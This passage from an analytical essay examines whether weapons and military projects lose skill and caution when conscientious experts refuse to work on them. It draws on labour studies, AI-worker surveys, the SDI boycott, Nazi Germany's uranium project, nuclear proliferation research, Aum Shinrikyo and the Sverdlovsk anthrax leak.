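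If able people also avoid harmful employers, a weapons laboratory would have fewer talented staff as well as fewer conscientious ones. The Swedish figures only weakly support the idea that able people avoid such employers. Much of the raw difference in ability between industries probably comes from the kind of work each one does. People rated education among the most sustainable industries and coal mining among the least, and schools need more graduates than mines do. When Krueger and colleagues allowed for schooling, location and other characteristics, men with high reasoning scores were only about 1.4 percentage points more likely to work in a sustainable industry.

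The pay gap was also smallest among the best paid, falling from 16.3% near the bottom of the wage distribution to 3.3% near the top. If the most sought-after people were the most willing to give up money for a clean employer, we would expect the gap to widen towards the top. Top earners may still turn down some jobs outright, which the wages of those who accept would not fully reflect.

A study in Brazil points the other way. In *Polarizing Corporations*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues worked with the country's largest job platform to test experimentally how firms' environmental, social and governance practices affect where people want to work. Highly educated, white and politically liberal job-seekers had the strongest preference for responsible firms. Education is a rough guide to ability. But because politics also mattered, employers that repel educated liberals may have less trouble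 recruiting equally educated people with other views.

A project's reputation can change the quality of its staff even if skilled people are no more moral than others, because it changes how many people apply. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Hedblom, Hickman and List in which a firm that advertised its work as socially oriented got substantially more applicants. A project with a bad reputation would presumably get fewer and have to be less selective.

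Suppose a project wants 100 people and has 1,000 applicants whose ability follows a bell curve. If it can identify the best 100, their average ability is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If 300 applicants stay away for reasons unrelated to ability, the best 100 of the remaining 700 average 1.58. The project loses 0.17 standard deviations of ability, even though the refusers are no more able on average than the other applicants. A weak correlation between ability and conscience would lower the average candidate's ability by only 0.1 standard deviations.

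All this assumes that people avoid harmful employers for much the same reasons, and to the same extent, as they seek out good ones. The second experiment by Schneider and colleagues casts doubt on that. Moral types avoided the harmful job but did not particularly favour the good one, which paid about the same as neutral work. But in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) found that people in two online labour markets asked for less pay after learning that an employer was socially responsible. The results may differ because one concerns a particular task and the other an employer's reputation. Either way, evidence about green companies is a poor guide to how many engineers would refuse to build a weapon.

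### Can higher pay buy the skill back?

A wage premium shows that some people want extra money to do the work, but it doesn't show how skilled the people who accept it are. A project with enough money may be able to hire staff as skilled as those who refused. In the equation above, someone with a high θ will still accept if w is high enough.

Some participants seemed unwilling to do the harmful work at any realistic price. In the first study, 21.5% of moral types did not offer to do it in any of the 15 rounds, compared with 4.3% of immoral types. They could have asked for up to CHF 50 a round, about 17 times what neutral work paid. Such refusals hardly matter if a project can find other people with the same skills, but money may not help if only a few people in the world have those skills and they all refuse. Defence programmes that researchers boycotted, such as American missile defence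 in the 1980s, are a better test of this than a laboratory task anyone could do.

Paying higher wages also leaves less money for other staff. If a laboratory with a fixed payroll has to pay everyone 7.4% more, it can employ about 7% fewer people, and a premium of 14.8% means about 13% fewer. Employers in the first study had automated limits on what they would pay, and they filled about 1.2 fewer jobs a round in the harmful market than in the neutral one, despite paying higher wages. A laboratory may therefore lose skill by having a smaller team, even if its members are equally able.

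Higher wages bring back skilled people more easily than conscientious ones. When a project raises wages, the first to change their minds are people only slightly more reluctant than the existing staff, and the most conscientious are the last to accept. The project may therefore regain its engineers but still have few people who would object to a bad plan. However, workers in the second study were more likely to pay to reduce harm when their wages were higher, so well-paid staff may be more willing to bear the cost of a precaution.

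Employers may also have to pay more after a scandal. Krueger and colleagues found that Swedish firms paid about 1.5% more in years when bad news about their environmental, social or management record increased. Staff may want higher pay to work somewhere with a worse reputation, but the firms may instead have been paying bonuses for extra work or to stop people leaving.

### What AI professionals think of military work

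Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, surveyed people in the AI industry about working on Pentagon-funded projects. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, they emailed about 4,000 people in the United States whose online profiles listed AI skills, and 160 replied. About 38% felt positive about such work, nearly 40% were neutral and under a quarter were negative.

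The survey is from spring 2020, two years after the protests at Google over Project Maven and well before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of opinion now. Only 4% of the people contacted replied, and those with strong feelings about the military may have been more or less likely than others to reply. Removing the words "defense" and "national security" from the invitation made no clear difference to the response rate.

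Support depended heavily on the project, so a single figure for willingness to do "military work" would hide the differences between projects. Aiken and colleagues described one of five imaginary contracts, chosen at random, to each respondent. Of those who read about a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. These groups had just 21 and 19 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, also had separate questions about lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance and military logistics.

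If roughly 42% of the whole field were willing to join, and willingness had nothing to do with ability, a project with 1,000 possible applicants would have to choose its 100 staff from 420 people. The average ability of its staff would then be 1.30 standard deviations above the mean, instead of the 1.75 it could get by choosing from all 1,000. That loss would be substantial for a project that depends on exceptional people, but less serious for one that needs only competent engineers.

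When people gave the most convincing reason to refuse in their own words, 59% cited a concern about causing harm. Practical reasons such as money, bureaucracy and limits on publishing were among the next most common. Those who felt positive about Pentagon work often named security clearances and poorly resourced projects as drawbacks, while only 6% of those who felt negative did. Cutting paperwork might win over people who were already sympathetic but do little to bring back those with moral objections. A greater foreign threat would probably have a similar effect, since 40% of the positive group said it would make them more willing, compared with only 9% of the negative group.

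Interesting problems were the most popular reason to accept Pentagon work, followed by access to unusual resources such as data and computing power. Both may appeal most to very able researchers, who could make the best use of them. A military project can therefore attract some of the most skilled people while repelling many of the most conscientious.

A project can lose people without anyone resigning. Aiken and colleagues asked respondents what they would do if their employer bid for the contract they had read about, and 20% said they would avoid working on it. This was the most common answer for the battlefield projects. An engineer who quietly moves to another team stays at the company, so counting resignations would understate how much skill and conscience the military project had lost.

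In a more recent poll of 1,976 American adults, published by ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, 49% supported research on AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21% favoured deployment. 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% thought companies should give the military full access. The poll took place on February 25, 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which may have affected the answers. Public opinion matters for recruitment because, as Schneider and colleagues found, people avoid work that others consider immoral. AI engineers may be warier than the public, since they trusted the military less to develop AI in the 2020 survey.

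## Did defence programmes that lost scientists become weaker?

In 1985 thousands of American scientists began refusing to work on missile defence. Two years earlier, President Reagan had called for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon had then set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars, to look for one. The SDI paid for research on lasers, particle beams, interceptor rockets and the computers that would direct them in battle.

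The SDI office opened a branch to fund universities and small firms, and its recruitment drive in spring 1985 quickly drew about 3,000 inquiries from scientists. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge to refuse the money. By 1986, 6,700 people had signed it. Of these, 3,850 were professors or senior researchers, and the rest were graduate students or researchers early in their careers. In *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the anti-war magazine Science for the People, Steve Nadis reported that the American signers included 19 Nobel laureates and 57% of the faculty in the 20 top-rated US physics departments. SDI therefore lost access to many very able people. Nadis gave no comparable figure for lower-ranked departments, so we can't tell from the 57% whether the best physicists refused more often than ordinary ones.

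### Withholding a good name

Signers wanted to withhold their prestige as well as their labour. In the version of the pledge published by the American Physical Society, they warned that taking part would "give legitimacy to this program" when it needed support in Congress. In the Cornell petition, which Physics Today's *Science Board and OSTP want to dump academic pork barrel* quoted in July 1985, they also argued more simply that SDI depended on individual scientists agreeing to do the research.

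They had good reason to think SDI wanted to benefit from their reputations. James Ionson, who ran its university grants, had told researchers that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to be more generous, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. MIT's president, Paul Gray, protested that SDI was using universities to obtain an "implicit institutional endorsement". MIT still let its staff take the grants, because it thought academic freedom covered choosing research as well as criticising it.

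The usual objection, that somebody else will do the job, is weaker against this kind of boycott, because a less famous physicist may do the same experiment perfectly well but will impress Congress less.

Some opponents of the boycott shared the signers' doubts about SDI. Jack Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, said he was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged "extreme caution" in pressing colleagues to refuse its money. He argued that academics should judge the merit of each other's research, but that it would damage universities if they also began judging which causes were just. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, declined to sign a separate statement against SDI because he thought scientists should wait for the data before choosing sides. His argument is weaker against the pledge, since someone can reasonably refuse to help with a project before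 knowing whether it will work. Ruina's argument applies whether or not SDI was a good idea, and it was hard for the pledge's organisers to answer because a boycott without social pressure would probably have been much smaller.

### Did missile defence run short of skill?

SDI had no trouble spending its money. The table combines budget figures from *SDI* (Physics Today, January 1987) with Robert Krinsky's university figures from *Science and the Military*.

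| Fiscal year | Requested for SDI | Approved by Congress | Paid to universities (1982 dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $24 million |
| 1986 | $4.0 billion | $3.1 billion | $133 million |
| 1987 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion | $101 million |

SDI's funding for universities rose more than fivefold while the pledge was spreading, then fell by about a quarter in 1987, although SDI's total budget grew. The boycott may have contributed to the fall, but so may the timing of grants. But universities received only about 5% of SDI's money at the peak. SDI had started with roughly $1 billion of missile-defence work already under way at national laboratories and military contractors. Most of their staff could not join a boycott without leaving their jobs. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Labs told Nadis that for such people a pledge not to work on SDI "is the same as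 saying you want to quit your job".

SDI officials gave conflicting accounts of the effect. A spokesman said in October 1987 that there had been "absolutely no impact". Ionson, whose original orders were to recruit the country's most brilliant minds, now said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". That may be true of work a manager can divide up, such as testing hundreds of materials, but it is much less likely when a project needs one person to notice that the whole design is wrong. SDI's director, General James Abrahamson, said in 1985 that only "a few diehards" opposed the programme, but admitted a year later that the campaign was "having a lot of impact". He seemed to mean its impact on scientists' support for SDI, and did not mention any research that had suffered for lack of staff.

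By early 1987 SDI was pursuing fewer kinds of weapon, although its budget was still growing. According to Physics Today, it had shelved space-based lasers, scaled back its electromagnetic guns and, by one count, reduced or restructured almost half its projects. The magazine reported that James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought the programme was collapsing for technological, strategic, financial and above all political reasons; he did not list a shortage of researchers. From 1985 to 1987 Congress approved 28% less for SDI than the Pentagon had asked for.

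The boycott may have contributed to those cuts. A congressional aide told Nadis that scientists' repeated objections had influenced Congress and the public, though he could not say how much of the change was due to the pledge. Scientists also expressed doubts about SDI outside the boycott. In a 1986 poll, 98% of the members of the National Academy of Sciences in the most relevant fields thought SDI could not effectively defend the population. In April 1987 the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least a decade to find out whether lasers and similar weapons could work. Congress also had to worry about the cost. If the boycott weakened SDI, it probably did so mainly by helping to persuade Congress to spend less, and only slightly by depriving laboratories of skill.

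### David Parnas and the critics who stayed

David Parnas's resignation from a panel that advised SDI on computing shows how little extra talent might have helped. He explained his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and was not a pacifist. The panel paid its ten members $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*.

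Parnas thought nobody could ever trust the software SDI needed. It would have to tell warheads from decoys without anyone knowing beforehand what either would look like, and keep working while the enemy destroyed some of its computers. It would also have to work the first time, since nobody could test it under realistic conditions or correct it during an attack. He wrote that even "the most competent programmers in the world" could not avoid serious bugs in large programs. If he was right, SDI could not have built a reliable shield even with the help of everyone who signed the pledge.

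Other computer scientists disagreed. John McCarthy (1985), who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in a letter that such critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI.

Parnas also wrote that nobody on the panel had built battle-management software, that it had no experts in calculating trajectories, and that every member stood to profit if SDI continued. He thought the SDI office was too busy promoting the programme to judge the quality of its research. These weaknesses existed while Parnas was on the panel, so they are better evidence of how SDI chose its advisers than of the effect of losing him. The panel later criticised the idea of designing the weapons first and writing the software afterwards, and recommended designing them together so that the software would be manageable. This was a much milder criticism than his.

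Leaving gave Parnas a larger audience. He told a congressional committee in December 1985 that the country could not have confidence in the software (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). Richard Ruquist, a physicist with 27 years in defence research, explained in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars--And A Good Job* (1988) that he resigned from an SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme publicly. He had calculated the previous summer that a space-based shield would be vulnerable to attack, but kept working on it while it was only a distant research project. He left when the defence secretary announced plans to deploy a system within five to ten years.

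People who criticised SDI from inside sometimes suffered for it. Roy Woodruff managed X-ray laser research at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. He resigned from that post in October 1985 because two prominent colleagues, Edward Teller and Lowell Wood, were giving the government what he called "overly optimistic, technically incorrect statements" about the results. According to Woodruff, the laboratory then moved him to an entry-level analyst's job. The director of an Army laboratory in Illinois ordered his staff to stop working with scientists who opposed SDI, and withdrew the order only after heavy criticism. A senior Pentagon official said in 1986 that researchers were free to speak out, but that he was also free not to fund them.

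Internal criticism continued despite the boycott. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) organised an open letter to Congress from current and former staff of government and industrial laboratories. They wrote that making nuclear weapons obsolete was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. About 2,100 people from more than 130 laboratories signed. The letter's sponsors included a former head of theoretical work at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Even SDI's chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, doubted that Reagan's plan was the answer, according to the Potomac Institute's *Sword of Heat*. Many scientists stayed and objected, so the boycott cannot have left SDI without critics. It is harder to tell whether managers listened to them less because the most determined opponents were outside.

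### Scientists expelled from Nazi Germany

Nadis compared the boycott to a protest in 1957, when 18 leading West German scientists publicly refused to help make nuclear weapons. He believed the protest had ended a government bomb project, but this is an exaggeration, because West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make such weapons. The 18 included Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, who had both worked on Germany's uranium project during the Second World War. That project had lost scientists mainly through exclusion, because from 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from the universities, and many of them left the country.

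Economists can use the dismissals to measure what happens when a research group suddenly loses good people for reasons unrelated to its work. In *Peer effects in science* (2012), Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He compared scientists who stayed in departments that lost many colleagues with those in departments that lost few, and found no effect on their productivity. Even losing a very distinguished colleague made no measurable difference to the scientists who remained.

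The dismissals did hurt students. Another version of the paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, reports that the quality of a department's professors mattered a great deal for its doctoral students. The professors themselves depended more on good co-authors, who often worked elsewhere. Someone who began a doctorate in 1934 could have been an experienced researcher by 1942, so the dismissals probably weakened the uranium project partly by worsening the training of scientists who were not dismissed.

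Waldinger's later study, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), compared the loss of scientists with the bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the damage lasted for decades. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary. The two studies' findings are compatible because a department loses the papers its dismissed members would have written, even if the remaining members publish as much as before.

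These results suggest that the expulsions seriously harmed German science, but they are an imperfect guide to the effect on a weapons project. Waldinger measured academic publications, which one person or a few people can produce, whereas a reactor needs a large team and tonnes of rare materials. The expulsions also helped Germany's rivals. Leo Szilard and Edward Teller, who had both worked in Germany before 1933, helped produce the 1939 letter that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. In the race model, when people move from one team to another, the gap between the teams changes by twice what the first team loses.

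### The graphite measurement

The best-known example of German scientific failure in the war is a measurement by the physicist Walther Bothe. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. Graphite and heavy water both work, and graphite is much easier to obtain. But in January 1941 Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans then depended on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly cut off. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) treats Bothe's result as an experimental error with profound consequences.

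Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) disagree in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They reconstructed the experiment with modern simulation software and found that Bothe had been largely right about the graphite he had. Absorption here is in millibarns, a measure of how likely an atom is to capture a neutron. Boron is the most harmful impurity.

| Material | Absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
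| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |
| Best American graphite | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| German graphite that Bothe tested | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Bothe did make mistakes. He calculated an absorption of 9.2 millibarns, partly because he used an inaccurate figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, but American physicists used almost the same figure. He then burned some of the graphite and measured the ash to see how much of the absorption came from impurities. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, so he attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself. But some of the boron impurity had escaped as gas during the burning, and scientists did not understand how that happened until the 1950s.

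Several months later another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron, but Bothe apparently never learned of his results directly. Park and colleagues calculate that if Bothe had known of them, and had used the better scattering figure he adopted in 1944, he would have got 5.0 millibarns for carbon, close to the 4.9 the Americans used. Germany therefore had people skilled enough to get the right answer, but their results did not reach the person who needed them.

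Even with the right answer, the German team would still have needed a source of pure graphite. The best American graphite was made from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's main manufacturer had also used American coke until imports stopped in January 1940. A stronger team might have searched harder for a purer source, but it would also have needed money and industrial help.

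### Money, priority and two rival teams

Germany began the war with excellent nuclear physicists. Heisenberg had won the 1932 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Hahn had helped discover nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. But in December 1941, as the war in Russia went badly, the army told the institutes that it could justify the work only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. The army then cut its funding and gave up control of the project. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the munitions minister, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it could not enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker for a reactor, but no bomb programme. The American programme was expanding at the same time and eventually cost nearly $2 billion.

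*Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), an account sympathetic to Heisenberg, describes him as very happy with Speer's decision because it spared him the choice between building a bomb and risking his life by refusing. If so, his conscience was never tested. After the war, some of the scientists suggested that they had deliberately failed so that Hitler would not get the bomb. Reed thinks they invented this self-serving story after learning how far ahead the Americans were.

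The project also wasted resources. Two groups, one under Heisenberg and one under the army physicist Kurt Diebner, competed for the same scarce uranium and heavy water. In 1943 Diebner suspended uranium cubes in heavy water and got better results than anyone before him in Germany, but Heisenberg's group kept using flat plates until late 1944. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, an attempt to make heavy water in Germany stalled in disputes with the chemical company I. G. Farben over prices and patents. Air raids also forced laboratories to move to the countryside. In 1942 Heisenberg and his colleague Robert Döpel had estimated that a chain reaction would take about ten tonnes of uranium metal and five of heavy water. The last German reactor experiment, in 1945, used about 1.5 tonnes of each.

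Nobody can say how much of Germany's failure came from the expulsions, because many causes acted together. If the dismissed physicists had stayed, Germany might have understood reactors sooner and taken a bomb more seriously, but it would still have lacked uranium, heavy water and the government's support. Reed judges that by late 1942 Germany was far behind in funding, staff, priority and management as well as in scientific understanding.

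### Fires in Leipzig and a block of cadmium

The project was careless as well as weak. In December 1941 a reactor experiment in Leipzig caught fire because it contained powdered uranium, which can ignite in air. Heisenberg and Döpel used more than three-quarters of a tonne of the powder in their next experiment, inside an aluminium sphere in a tank of water. The sphere was destroyed on 23 June 1942. Reed says that hydrogen from the water exploded. Others think that air got in during a check for leaks and ignited the powder, and that the heat boiled the water until steam burst the sphere. Heisenberg and Döpel barely escaped injury. Döpel recommended solid uranium for all future experiments only after this second accident.

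None of the German reactors had a proper control system. Heisenberg believed that a reactor would stabilise itself at about 800°C, because hot uranium captures more neutrons without splitting. Reed explains that Heisenberg had overlooked how little this would affect neutrons already slowed by the moderator. Even if the reactor had stabilised at that temperature, it might have melted or caused a chemical explosion. Enrico Fermi's first reactor in Chicago had several sets of control rods, and any single rod could stop the reaction.

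The last German experiment took place in a rock cellar in the village of Haigerloch in March 1945. The physicists pumped in the heavy water in stages, measured the neutrons at each stage and planned to stop if the readings rose too fast. They also had a block of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to throw into the reactor if the reaction still went out of control. But they had few instruments and not enough radiation shielding above the reactor.

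Their lack of materials probably kept them safe. A chain reaction sustains itself when each generation of neutrons produces at least as many in the next, a ratio of 1 or more. Later calculations put the ratio at Haigerloch at about 0.85, and the reactor would have had to be about 50% larger to reach 1. At that size, the people in the cellar might have had to rely on the cadmium block to survive. Screening out scientists could therefore have made the project both less careful and less dangerous, because it never became capable enough for its worst safety failing to matter. The project's weakness did not protect it from the Leipzig fires, which needed no chain reaction.

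The loss of scientists may not explain the missing safeguards. Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist on the project, mistakenly believed that reactors would stabilise themselves. The expelled physicists might have corrected him, but Diebner's group, which disagreed with him about how to arrange the uranium, did not build control systems either.

### Rulers who undermine their scientists

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), puts more weight on management than on talent. By his count, all seven countries that began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 got the bomb, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded (South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and those three took about 17 years on average.

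Hymans argues that scientists work best when they have professional autonomy, the freedom to organise their work and judge it by their own standards. States with strong, independent institutions usually allow this, but rulers who govern through fear and personal favours often set impossible deadlines, promote loyal people over competent ones and punish bad news. Scientists respond by hiding problems, losing interest or leaving.

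Iraq is one of Hymans's main cases. In 1979 Saddam Hussein's security services arrested and tortured Hussain al-Shahristani, a leading nuclear scientist. They also detained his colleague Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had protested. The regime released Jafar in 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and put him to work on a secret weapons programme. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later. China, by contrast, tested a bomb in 1964, less than a decade after deciding to build one. Hymans gives some of the credit to Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge, who protected the scientists from much of the political turmoil under Mao.

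Hymans argues that international cooperation on civilian nuclear energy may have slowed Yugoslavia's weapons effort by giving dissatisfied scientists contacts abroad and a way to leave. His example from Argentina shows that a ruler who is free to choose staff can choose badly. President Juan Perón trusted an Austrian-born physicist, Ronald Richter, with a laboratory on a remote island, and announced in 1951 that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Argentine scientists inspected the work the following year and found that he had not.

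If Hymans is right, a shortage of scientists often results from bad management, which may itself cause most of the damage to the programme. Frightened scientists who hide their failures also make a programme less careful, even if none of them resigns.

The figures alone don't prove Hymans's case, partly because the average of 17 years comes from only three programmes. Most of the early starters were also great powers with strong industries, while later ones faced export controls and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Nuclear knowledge had spread widely by then, which should have made the task easier, but it is hard to say which effect was larger. Pakistan and North Korea also don't fit his argument well, since both built bombs without the kind of institutions he thinks scientists need.

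Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists and officials for *Unclear Physics* (2016), thinks Iraq came close to success before the Gulf War interrupted the work. She argues that the programme suffered from too little oversight for long periods because the state was often too weak to supervise its scientists properly, whereas Hymans thinks there was too much interference.

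## Were biological and chemical weapons programmes with less expertise safer?

The German reactor project had no control rods, but it had too little uranium for this to cause a disaster. Biological and chemical weapons are a harder test of whether weakness makes a dangerous project safe, because they don't require tonnes of rare materials and even a private group can try to make them.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s with plenty of money but few experienced specialists. The Soviet Union's far larger biological weapons programme included Biopreparat, which recruited trained scientists behind a civilian cover. Aum's biological weapons apparently harmed nobody, but its nerve gas killed more than 20 people. A single accident in the Soviet programme killed at least 66.

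### A rich sect with few specialists

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and Asahara had decided that it should hasten the end of the world. The fullest account of its weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. It drew on interviews with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises the study's findings on the biological work, but it is not an independent account, because Bleek helped with the early stages of the study.

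The sect had many educated members. A 1995 statement by US Senate staff, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, lists its leaders' qualifications. The chief scientist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and had reportedly joined because Aum's laboratories were better than his university's. Another leader had a master's in artificial intelligence and had worked for Japan's space agency. But most of the sect's scientists were young and inexperienced, and in 1994 the sect tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had trained as a virologist but was trying to make weapons from bacteria.

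In 1990, after Aum's candidates were humiliated in a parliamentary election, Asahara ordered his followers to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. They sprayed large amounts of liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities didn't notice. In 1993 the sect released what it hoped was deadly anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential area. Neighbours complained about the smell, and police took samples but did not test them until after the sect's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Some birds and pets may have died, but apparently no people did.

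Aum's members were ineffective and also careless with their own safety. One fell into a tank of the supposed botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, and several others accidentally breathed in the anthrax material. None of them reported becoming ill. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never obtained a dangerous form of either agent. If it had, he thinks, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it while making and spreading it.

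### Secrecy and obedience

Aum's organisation made its shortage of skill worse. Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reprints the main findings of the Danzig study's first edition. The leaders did most of the important weapons work themselves, which helped keep it secret but prevented them from using other members' skills. The sect's hierarchy also gave money and authority to people badly placed to judge the work. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), leaders often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

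Nobody in Aum could safely object, either. The leaders persuaded, isolated or killed dissidents, and in 1989 they killed a member who was trying to leave. About a dozen people in the inner circle had personally committed crimes for the sect, which made it hard for them to consider leaving. Members could hardly use either of the options Hirschman describes, leaving an organisation or complaining from inside it.

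Aum was therefore short of skill, badly managed and without internal critics. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied its nuclear and chemical projects, blame many of its difficulties on fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. A sensible leader might have achieved more with the same staff.

### Why the chemical weapons killed people

The same leaders, with the same money and the same obsession with secrecy, did make the nerve gas sarin. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, they killed eight people and injured about 140 with it in Matsumoto on 27 June 1994. On 20 March 1995, five leaders released sarin on three Tokyo subway lines. The ministry counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in that attack, while *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack* gives 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. Aum's sarin attacks therefore killed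 21 or 22 people.

Aum's biological and chemical programmes had the same leaders, so bad management can't fully explain why only the chemical one succeeded. Danzig thought the main difference was the kind of skill each needed. He said making biological weapons takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while someone with the right training in chemistry can make chemical weapons by following a recipe. Aum had a trained chemist for its chemical work but a virologist for its work on bacteria. It is hard to tell how much this mismatch mattered, because a better-matched team might also have failed to make biological weapons.

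Aum eventually substituted chemical weapons for the biological ones that had failed. A lack of skill may therefore protect the public less than it seems to, because a determined group can switch to something it finds easier. The first edition of the study warned that a terrorist group's failures may be a sign that it will succeed if it persists.

Once Aum could make poisons, its carelessness probably began to hurt its own members. In the months before the subway attack, the sect publicised reports that some members had fallen ill from sarin, which it blamed on American and Japanese aircraft. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the gas had most likely leaked from Aum's own supplies. Both the chemical and the biological programmes had repeated accidents, but the leaders did not stop them.

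The police had more effect on Aum, even though they were very lax in pursuing it. When they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the sect feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. But fear of the police could also make Aum more dangerous. Asahara ordered the subway attack because he expected a police raid and hoped to prevent it.

### Skills that are hard to write down

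Danzig's "hands-on feel" is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and from colleagues and cannot fully write down. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that biological weapons are hard to make in large part because they require this kind of knowledge. She studied past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that a successful programme needed the right information and expertise, but its people also had to be able to learn from each other and solve problems together.

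According to scholars' summary of her later book in a roundtable for ISSF, a forum on international security, she thinks a programme's use of tacit knowledge depends on how it organises its work, whether its managers rely on trust or tyranny, and whether its specialists understand each other's technical language. It also depends on outside conditions such as money, foreign help and political priority.

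This explains why secrecy can do so much damage. Weapons programmes often divide their work into compartments, so that each team knows only what it needs for its own task. If one team's results stop working when a second team tries to use them, the first team may know from experience what went wrong, but it never sees the failure and the second team cannot ask about it. This can happen even when both teams are excellent at their own jobs. Similarly, in wartime Germany, Hanle's discovery of boron in the graphite apparently never reached Bothe directly.

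Even the large state programmes struggled with these problems. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) sums up the American programme as "scientific progress, operational failure" and the Soviet one as "failed integration". She lists rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy among the Soviet programme's problems. A reviewer of her work agrees that the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum programmes all produced little of military use, but had not checked the historical details (*Book review*). The Soviet programme was far more capable than Aum's but still got much less from its scientists than their number and training would suggest.

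Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches at George Mason University, thinks that even a thorough understanding of civilian biology does not easily translate into skill at making weapons (George Mason University, 2024). If she is right, a programme can't replace an experienced team just by hiring equally clever people. Calculations based on the average ability of a project's applicants may therefore underestimate the damage when experienced people leave. The newcomers may also make more mistakes at first, since working safely in a laboratory partly takes practice.

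### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg, began to fall ill with anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. Compound 19 belonged to the army, and Biopreparat was the civilian part of the weapons programme, so the accident is better evidence about the Soviet programme as a whole than about Biopreparat.

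The official story held up for years. According to the National Security Archive, the American biologist Matthew Meselson reviewed the intelligence reports and doubted that a leak was to blame. An American professor who lived in Sverdlovsk at the time reported nothing unusual. In 1988 two Soviet doctors visited the United States and described 96 cases and 64 deaths, all of which they attributed to infected animals and meat. Meselson and three of his future co-authors found their account plausible but wanted more evidence.

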